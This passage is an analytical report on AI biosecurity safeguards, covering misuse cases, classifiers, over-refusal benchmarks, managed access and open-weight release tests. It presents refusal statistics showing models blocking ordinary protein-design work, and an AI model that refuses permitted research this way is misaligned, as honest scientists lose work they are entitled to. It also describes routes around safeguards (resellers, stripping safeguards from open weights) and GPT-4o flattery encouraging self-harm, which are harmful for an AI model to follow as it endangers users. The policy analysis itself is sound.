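Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the report appeared two days after one of the company's researchers announced his resignation over concerns that AI developers were not acting responsibly. A company in that position benefits from cases that make its models look powerful and its staff vigilant. The cases also fit the policies Anthropic favours. In his essay, published two days after the report, Amodei called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China.

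The resignation probably had little to do with the timing, because two days is too short to investigate and write up eight months of cases. The planned share sale is a better reason for caution, but it also gave Anthropic a motive to leave out embarrassing facts, and the report includes several. Claude wrote a suspect grant application in an hour, a banned operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching the model through Anthropic's partners. These admissions are more credible than the claims that favour Anthropic, such as the judgement that the bird flu researcher got only limited help.

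Outsiders cannot check either kind of claim because the names, conversations and most of the scientific details are secret. There are good reasons for the secrecy, but Anthropic could let independent reviewers see the records in confidence. Weber and Monarez reviewed the finished report, which is a much weaker test than examining the conversations behind it.

### Warnings between companies

The chikungunya platform used models from more than one developer, so no single company could see all of its activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, reported that other kinds of threat activity are also seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involve several AI models.

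Companies have established ways to share information about hacking. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 and sorted their methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing public database of attackers' techniques. Some of the results appeared in the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The hacking sections of the September report also list technical traces that other companies can look for. The biological section has no such list, and a public catalogue of suspicious biological methods could itself teach people how to do harm.

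Private warnings are therefore more suitable for biology, and Anthropic sent some about the chikungunya platform to other AI companies and governments. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the year from summer 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Decoder summarised. By contrast with Anthropic, OpenAI reportedly suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, though no law required it to. These users had stated their aims openly, so the case for telling someone was in one respect stronger than in Anthropic's five cases.

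Companies should decide what to share based on whom the information concerns. They can tell every developer about a reseller that helps customers get round safeguards, since this reveals little biology and the reseller chose that business. A scientist's name is more sensitive. If one company wrongly suspects a virologist and tells all the others, the virologist could lose access to every leading model without learning why. A company that passes on a name should have evidence about the person's conduct, beyond their nationality or employer, and the person should be able to contest it.

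### The cost of cutting off honest scientists

All five projects had plausible benefits. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, and work on chikungunya could lead to treatments for the disease, which Anthropic says has no licensed one. If the scientists were honest, the bans slowed this work and hurt people who might have benefited from it, though those people will never know.

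Anthropic chose to accept such mistakes because missing a real weapons project could be far worse. This is a sound reason for a ban when the research could start a pandemic. It is less convincing for a venom that cannot spread, because the worst outcome is much less severe and the medical purpose is credible. A broad rule would also affect many legitimate researchers. If Anthropic had cut off all 35 research efforts from the 30-day search because of their institutions, most of the bans would have stopped ordinary civilian science.

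Whole countries can lose access in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to close two of its models to users abroad on national security grounds. The order was temporary and applied equally to hospitals and weapons laboratories. Even some scientists inside the United States resent the company's caution. In a guest post that month on the blog Cremieux, titled *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons.

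Anthropic now believes it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, and Weber wants the same restriction. Checks on identity and purpose would save many honest scientists from being wrongly blocked by a filter, but they would not help an honest virologist in a country that Anthropic excludes altogether, who would still have to choose between a weaker model and a reseller.

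## Restricting biological help to checked users

The largest AI developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. They test each new model against this capability threshold and add safeguards before release if the model may have crossed it. The published thresholds for biology are nearly identical. As summarized by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for Active Site's trial, a model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. This threshold concerns uplift to novices, so it fits poorly with Anthropic's five cases, where the users were trained scientists.

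### The evidence that triggers safeguards

Companies first acted on these thresholds without having shown that their models met them. Anthropic had not shown this when it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protection to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published the following month, called it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that carries out tasks on the web, as having "High" biological capability, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that year that its most powerful model might have dangerous biological abilities.

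This precautionary approach leaves a lot to each company's judgement. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological (CB) risks, although the company gave outsiders a version of the model so that they could assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own. The reviewers want an outside assessment because they think Anthropic's finding relies largely on subjective evidence. They also ask the company to give the model more computing power during the tests, or to justify the amount it chose.

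Weak evidence does limited harm when it leads a company to add safeguards too early. The weakness matters more when a company concludes that a model is still below the next danger level, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2, because a mistake could leave the public with too little protection.

### How the safeguards work

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but knowledge about pathogens also helps people make vaccines. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes its behaviour but leaves the ability in place. Because of these weaknesses, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in a 2025 brief, developers also use classifiers. Staff or software can also review an account's activity over time, which may reveal a pattern that no single message shows. But it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without intruding on people's privacy or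 flagging ordinary research.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how one of these classifiers works. When it detects a forbidden biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system has Opus 5 answer instead. Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so it could give an attacker less help. The classifier learns what to block from a "constitution", a written set of rules. To improve it, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

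Anthropic blocks requests that are clearly harmful or that it considers dual-use, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. When Fable 5 came out, the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology. Anthropic chose this because perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin, and in its own tests about 85% fewer biology-related requests were switched to Opus 5, a weaker model. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier misses more of them than before.

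### Ten malicious conversations in a million

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. If ten in a million conversations about biology are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would, on average, catch 9.5 malicious conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need almost 1,700 hours, close to a year's full-time work.

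At this ratio, closing every flagged account would be unfair, because it would cut off more than a thousand honest users for each malicious one. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model does honest users much less harm, so it is a reasonable response to such an uncertain signal. The Frontier Model Forum also lists an experimental idea in which the system secretly slows its answers to users who seem suspicious, or gives them useless or wrong answers, but in this example nearly everyone it misled would be honest.

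A more precise filter would raise fewer false alarms, but they would still far outnumber the real ones. An 85% cut, similar to the fall Anthropic reported in switches to Opus 5, would leave 1,500 false alarms, or about 158 for each real one.

Identity checks give the developer information that the conversation does not contain. Professional biologists ask the kind of questions most likely to set off a filter. If they account for 6,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, a developer that checks who they are and stops filtering their requests would cut the total to 4,000.

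But some malicious people may pass the check. Suppose one of the ten malicious conversations comes from an insider at a real laboratory. The filter then covers only the other nine and misses 0.45 of them on average, while the insider's gets through every time. The expected number of misses rises from 0.5 to 1.45, and the additional risk comes from someone with training and equipment. If the developer continued to monitor checked users and caught half of the misuse among them, the expected number would fall to 0.95. Checking users can spare scientists most of the false alarms, but the developer still has to monitor the users it admits.

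### Refusals of ordinary research

Biologists complain that models refuse work their field considers routine. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) write in *RefusalBench* that, in their own experience, one company's model gave useful answers to the same prompts that another's refused within the same week. Refusals are most disruptive when a scientist uses a language model to run a series of specialised programs, because one refused step stops the whole series. *RefusalBench* also cites an earlier test of protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

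To measure the problem, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in their target. The mildest version concerned a human protein with no known security concerns, and the most sensitive a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. In a separate test, they used 15 requests that openly sought to make something more harmful and gave no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows how often six of the models refused in May 2026.

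| Model | Ordinary target | Most sensitive target | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% |

All six models refused nearly every openly harmful request, but their refusals of ordinary work ranged from 3% to 92%. A developer can evidently stop an obvious attacker without turning away a third of legitimate protein design. A wide safety margin may still help against someone who hides their purpose, which the 15 requests did not test. But Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as much ordinary work as Opus 4.6, with no benefit that this test could detect. Opus 4.6 already refused everything in the two more dangerous categories.

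It is less clear how often a model should refuse tasks with the most sensitive targets. These prompts still had a legitimate research purpose, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be a starting point for an antidote. Weidener and colleagues rank models by how much more often they refuse these tasks than ordinary ones, and Grok 4.20 comes first. This method counts a refusal as a success even when the task is work on an antidote.

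Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, used a different set of legitimate biology questions and found similar refusal rates for Claude. Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Developers have since released newer models. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch but is still more likely than Opus 5 to block a request.

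### Who gets past the filter

Managed access is meant to spare legitimate scientists these refusals without removing the filter for everyone. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the checks to each tool's risk, and gives criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and advice on verifying them. NTI adds that managed access also gives a basis for overseeing how people use the tool once they have it.

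Anthropic now sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has safeguards that limit its help in risky areas, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards evidently have little effect across science as a whole, but they would affect a virologist's work far more than that average suggests.

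OpenAI also has two levels of access. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main GPT models for approved biological work. A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for life sciences research that needs OpenAI's strongest biological abilities. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the customers OpenAI was working with at the model's launch in April 2026. OpenAI has to approve an organisation before it can use GPT-Rosalind, even if it has a subscription, and limits access to approved users.

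Google DeepMind has disclosed less about its safeguards. It uses classifiers on its Gemini models, but its 2025 report gave almost no information about them or its other safeguards. Test results suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a narrower safety margin than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and refuses few requests that are not openly harmful.

### What the checks cost scientists

An applicant to OpenAI has to describe its research purpose and supply further documents on request, possibly before it has published or patented anything. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is developing a system to monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would help close the gap that no-retention agreements left in the chikungunya case. Until that system is ready, Anthropic's only stated exception to the 30-day retention for Mythos 5.2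 is for certain cybersecurity customers who already have no-retention agreements.

Approval also takes time to organise. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world. Biologists and chemists could use only the Opus-class models, while physicists on the same plan could use a stronger one. Anthropic was still building an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only in September. The consultancy also advises scientists who use the public model to record every switch to the weaker one, because switching mid-study makes the results harder to reproduce.

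Large institutions in rich countries tend to get access first. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only in the United States, and Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that eligible organisations elsewhere could get it from June. The plan for academic laboratories still covers only American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A small institute abroad may have equally good scientists but no one whose job is to complete security forms. Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that identity checks can exclude legitimate people who need to remain anonymous, and that people can defeat the checks with stolen identities.

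### What an institution promises when it vouches for its users

OpenAI's terms transfer several duties to the customer organisation, which must confirm that its application is accurate and use the model only for approved work. The terms also describe procedures for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

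Most of these duties are assigned to the right party. A university can find out that a researcher has left, changed projects or begun to behave strangely, which OpenAI cannot easily learn from a conversation. But the organisation vouches for itself by ticking boxes on a form, and as Pirbright's licences showed, formal approval may reveal little about what happens inside a building. OpenAI can ask for more evidence at any time, and the checks will be much more useful if it does so before something goes wrong.

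The terms also require the organisation to reimburse OpenAI, including reasonable legal fees, if someone uses the organisation's access in breach of the terms and an injured person wins money from OpenAI. Government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt. The clause gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, but no university could cover the damage from a serious epidemic. It could also discourage organisations from reporting misuse promptly, because a report would give OpenAI evidence for a claim against them. OpenAI could reduce this problem by limiting what it would claim from an organisation that kept proper controls and reported misuse within 24 hours.

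A deployer that builds a product on a developer's model can add safeguards but cannot undo the developer's refusals. In Mahato's formula, the total share of legitimate requests stopped is *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*, where *P* is the share that the developer's model refuses and *D* is the share of the rest that the deployer's filter stops. The total is never less than *P*. If the model refuses 33% of legitimate requests and the filter stops 10% of the rest, about 40% are stopped in total.

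The deployer's additional filter may also achieve little. In the two arrangements that met Mahato's main standard, the Claude model's own refusals accounted for all of the separation between dual-use and harmless requests. The added filter made no difference in one and reduced the separation by 4.3 percentage points in the other. The test was small and covered only a few filters, but it suggests that a deployer contributes more by knowing its customers than by screening their questions a second time.

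Some duties should stay with the developer regardless of the contract. Only the developer can test what the underlying model can do, compare suspicious activity across customers and change the model. The developer should also tell the institution what to watch for.

### One strict company among lenient ones

Companies differ widely in how much their models refuse. *BioTIER (2026)* tested 52 models on high-risk biological prompts and found that they refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of them as intended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused 41.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 28.1%. Anthropic concentrates its protection on its most capable models. This is reasonable if the weaker ones add little danger, but the bird flu case leaves that uncertain.

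A strict company may do little for public safety if an equally capable rival is lenient. Suppose 100 malicious people ask the strict company's model for help and it refuses 95. If all 95 then try a rival that refuses only 10% of such people, about 85 get help there. Including the five who succeeded the first time, about 90 of the 100 get help, roughly as many as if the strict company had done nothing.

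In the worst case, a user refused by a strict company gets equally useful help from a more lenient company's model. But the lenient model may know much less, since refusal tests measure only whether a model answers, not how useful its answer is. Changing models also takes time, and the strict company may detect the first attempt and warn others. Its safeguards therefore matter most while its model is clearly ahead of its rivals' models. Misuse is even harder to prevent with models that people download and run themselves, because no company can check the users or block the answers.

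Honest biologists can switch to another company's assistant too, and have less reason to hesitate. Weidener and colleagues note that companies openly compete to claim the fewest mistaken refusals. A strict company that is losing scientists can loosen its filter for everyone or speed up its checks for people with good reasons to ask. Faster checks are usually safer because they keep the filter in place for users the company hasn't checked.

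SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns against relying on one company's caution. It cites Anthropic's decision to give selected companies and government agencies early access to a powerful model so that they could fix computer security weaknesses before others found them. SecureBio argues that this worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials who feared that people would get around its safeguards had to improvise a response.

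### A common way to judge safeguards

Companies wrote their own frameworks as voluntary promises, though some laws now give them more force. Each company reports on its safeguards differently, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations for comparing safeguards across companies.

Two of these concern what companies publish. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, including how often the safeguards wrongly stop harmless requests. They would also report, in a standard way, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once they have. This would prevent a company from looking safe merely because its model refuses everything, as Kimi K2.6 nearly did in Weidener's test, or from advertising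 fewer refusals without showing what else its model let through.

GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model. A single report on the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would be misleading, because the public and vetted laboratories use it under different safeguards. A reseller's platform may have yet another set of safeguards.

Another two recommendations are that companies state how their safeguards will become stronger as a model's biological uplift grows, even if it has not reached the next formal threshold, and explain how they reassess those safeguards when new findings emerge. At present, a model just over a threshold and one far beyond it can fall under the same level of protection.

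The last two would protect legitimate research. As models become more capable in science, developers would set up trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers and add other forms of oversight wherever they relax the model's own restrictions. In the example of a million conversations, monitoring provided that oversight and reduced the expected misses from 1.45 to 0.95.

GovAI says that current evaluations look mainly at the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine results from all three into "safeguard levels" that would show whether protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker.

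A shared benchmark needs an agreed list of requests that a model should refuse, and researchers do not yet have one. Mahato keeps the results from different tests separate because the tests' creators made different judgements about what is acceptable. Some questions must also stay secret, to avoid spreading dangerous ideas and to stop companies from training models on the answers. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their 15 harmful requests and published a digital fingerprint of each, so that researchers who obtain the text through approved channels can confirm it is genuine. Biologists should work with security specialists to draw up the list of requests to refuse, because biologists know which alarming requests are part of ordinary work.

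## Releasing models that anyone can download

Managed access works only while a developer, or a partner bound to it by contract, runs the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Developers have tried to limit the danger before release. Two examples from 2025 are OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of language models, and Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute (a non-profit research organisation in California) and its partners.

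### OpenAI's test of a worsened model

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biological material out of the training data and trained both models to refuse harmful requests. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could alter the models after release, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

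Tests of the finished model would have shown only how it behaved before anyone tampered with it. OpenAI's staff therefore also made a version of the larger model to comply with harmful requests and be as capable in the relevant biology as they could make it. They did not release this version. They had in mind an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a large computing budget.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this worsened version did not reach "High" biological capability, the level at which the company applies extra safeguards. The model answered written questions well, but on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it and every other model in the comparison scored below the median expert's 42%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiment, adds that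 the model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below "High".

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models as a whole more dangerous. On most of its tests, at least one existing open model from a Chinese developer (DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI) scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had made more dangerous. OpenAI had not altered the Chinese models in this way, so the comparison probably exaggerated any lead that gpt-oss had. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models, and wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

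METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the model and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. OpenAI alone decided whether the test results were good enough for release.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds more cause for concern in the same tests. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. OpenAI took reassurance from the fact that other open models did about as well, but this could equally be a reason to worry about all the open models.

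Comparing new models with existing ones also lets small increases in ability add up if every developer does it. Two of the three rival models came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. The next developer can cite gpt-oss in the same way. If ten successive releases each raised the abilities of open models by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution marginal, but the total increase would be 63%. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" threshold prevents this, provided that the developer would withhold a model that crossed it.

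### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 is a genome model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can predict whether a change in a gene is likely to be harmful and generate new genetic sequences. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe publishing the model's weights, code and training data. Because a genome model cannot refuse a request, they built their main safeguard into the training data.

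Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. After the first Evo was released, experts warned that a fully open model could contribute to accidents or misuse, and the developers worked with some of them on Evo 2. They wanted to share the model without spreading an ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause human disease.

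The exclusion had the intended effect on the model as released. Its predictions about proteins from human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. It still performed very well on human genes, including BRCA1, some variants of which raise the risk of breast cancer.

This safeguard also hinders honest researchers. The excluded viruses include those of livestock and crops as well as humans, so Evo 2 offers little help to a vet studying foot-and-mouth disease or a team trying to predict how influenza will change. Brixi and colleagues themselves advised caution about further training, and later work reviewed by Chan and colleagues has questioned how lasting such exclusions are.

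OpenAI and the Evo 2 team had different grounds for releasing their models. OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if others modified it. The Evo 2 team removed an ability and showed that the model lacked it at release. A developer could do both, and evidence that a model lacks an ability at release is much stronger when the developer has also tested how dangerous others could make the model.

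### Who gains the developer's powers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI published a better version of gpt-oss, people could keep using the old one.

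When anyone can download a model, some of the developer's powers pass to other people. A company that runs the model for customers can read their requests, filter the answers and close accounts. Anyone who modifies the model can correct a fault or remove a safeguard. A website that distributes the files can take down a dangerous version, but people keep the copies they already have. Someone who runs the model privately has full control over how it is used, and nobody else sees what they do with it.

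Hosting companies have more control over how a model is used when it is too large for most people to run themselves. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so most people have to use it through a company. Seven companies were offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out in July 2026, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). But Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B can run on a good laptop. In August it scored one point less on a general index of ability than GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size that the Chinese company Z.ai had released two months earlier. Safeguards at the hosting companies may therefore prevent misuse only briefly, until people can run a similar model at home.

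Modification is also very common. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 113,000 derivatives in Alibaba's Qwen family. Most people adapt a model to do some ordinary job better, but Casper and colleagues write that thousands of open text models were modified specifically to disable their safeguards. Several people in different countries may modify the same model in turn, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for harm.

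### Duties of developers, modifiers, hosts and users

| Party | Power after release | Duties in current proposals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | None over existing copies | Test worsened versions, release in stages, publish the results | Must decide before seeing how people use the model |
| Modifier | Can add or remove abilities and safeguards | Repeat the safety tests and compare the results with the original | May lack the money or skill, or mean harm |
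| Host | Can screen customers, watch for misuse and withdraw a version | Enforce rules on use, report incidents, remove dangerous models | Cannot reach copies held elsewhere |
| User | Full control of a private copy | Obey the licence, add safeguards where needed | Nobody else is watching |

Almost all of the developer's duties come before release. Casper and colleagues recommend that the developer first offer limited access, watch for unexpected uses and change its plans if necessary. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before it published the weights. That is long enough to find obvious faults but probably too short for a careful biological assessment. One proposal would make developers liable for released weights for five years, which would give them a reason to take longer.

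A model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions of it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) therefore offers a checklist for people who modify models. They would test again after a significant change, compare the results with the original model's and record any decline. A company that adapts a model for laboratory work can reasonably do this, but a student who makes a small change for a class project may not know how. EU law has its own rule on when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

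Hosts are the only party besides the developer that can watch many users at once. OpenAI acknowledged that companies might have to add safeguards to gpt-oss to match those in its own products. It trained the two gpt-oss models to put a host's instructions above a user's so that the host could set limits. Both were worse at this than OpenAI's hosted o4-mini, so a host that relies on written instructions alone would be taking a risk.

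Developers could use their licences to put pressure on companies that host their models. Willison notes that under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. That clause seems to have a commercial purpose, but a developer could use a similar one to require biological filters and customer checks. The revenue threshold would exempt small hosts, and other hosts could ignore the licence.

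A university that runs its own copy of a model is also its deployer. It has to decide who may use the model, whether to keep records and who reads them. Under managed access, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic would do part of that work and tell the university what it expected of users there.

The original developer should bear the most responsibility, because every copy stems from the developer's decision to release the model, and no later party can make up for a bad decision. Large hosting platforms should bear the next most. Asking much of the individuals and small groups who modify models would add paperwork for thousands of harmless projects and do little to stop the few people who want a dangerous model.

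### Access and scrutiny against irreversibility

Open models help many of the scientists whom managed access leaves out. A virologist in a country that Anthropic excludes can legally download one without a reseller. A hospital can run one without sending patients' details to another company. On a test of health conversations, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3. OpenAI said open models may be especially important in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles.

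Releasing a model for download also lets outsiders check a developer's claims without its permission. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a system close to the best available. Researchers depend on the company for access to a hosted model, so critics of Claude Mythos 5.1 could only ask Anthropic to arrange and publish an outside assessment of the model's biological risks.

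Open-weight models also increase competition, which complicates the debate about their safety. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, suggested in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor. This is a good reason to examine the companies' safety arguments closely, though those arguments could be correct even if the companies profit from making them.

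The case against release is that a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous enough to cause $10 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $200 million. If open access is worth $50 million a month, delaying release by three months to run more tests would cost $150 million. Tests that detect a dangerous model half the time would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, which is less than the delay costs. Tests that detect it 90% of the time would prevent $180 million, which is more. The figures are invented, but they show that whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the tests are to reveal the danger.

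Makers of biological tools have generally released the riskier ones as freely as the rest. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it. In that analysis, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### The strongest open models in late 2026

OpenAI's comparison from August 2025 is now badly out of date. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to publish the weights by 4 November. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the strongest open-weight model once the weights were published. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points for general ability, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

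General benchmark scores may overstate how much a downloadable model helps scientists. In Moonshot's own comparison on scientific computing tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1%, while Opus 5.5 scored 63.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. These scores don't measure help with dangerous biology, which requires a separate test.

Developers and governments have paid more attention to hacking than to biological misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, before its weights came out, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking.

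The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included biology in its tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. In November Z.ai held back the weights of a successor, GLM-5.4, until it had finished what it called "necessary safety hardening".

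Reflection, an American developer, included a biological weapons assessment in its November report on Beam, its first open-weight model. The assessment's conclusion rested on a small trial with novices, which is weak evidence. The company also reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures apply to Beam as released, and a modified copy could behave quite differently. OpenAI's 2025 experiment is still a better example of disclosure, because OpenAI reported how a version made more dangerous performed and how it compared with models people could already download.

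The Chinese government's support for open models may also have limits. President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai in July to encourage open-source AI, but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggested that China might now need some restrictions. Because the leading open models are Chinese, American rules alone would do little to control what people can download.

### A pause before release

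Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, want to make better use of the "embargo window", their term for the period between a developer's discovery of a worrying ability and the model's general release. During this time, independent auditors would examine the model, and the people who defend against outbreaks would prepare for its release. For example, DNA suppliers might update their screening, and public health laboratories might check their diagnostic tests.

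An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues consider 30 days a poor measure of readiness in biology, where assessing a model's risks can take weeks or months. They would start the access period when tests found a specified ability, and end it when the developer and its reviewers had completed agreed work, such as an audit or a screening update.

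They also warn that a company could use such a pause to shut out competitors or avoid liability, so they want access for qualified institutions in several countries, public criteria and a published account of what changed. For an open-weight model, the pause is also the last chance to keep the ability from spreading. A developer that would release the model regardless of the audit's findings would gain little from holding an audit.

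### Controlling the most sensitive data

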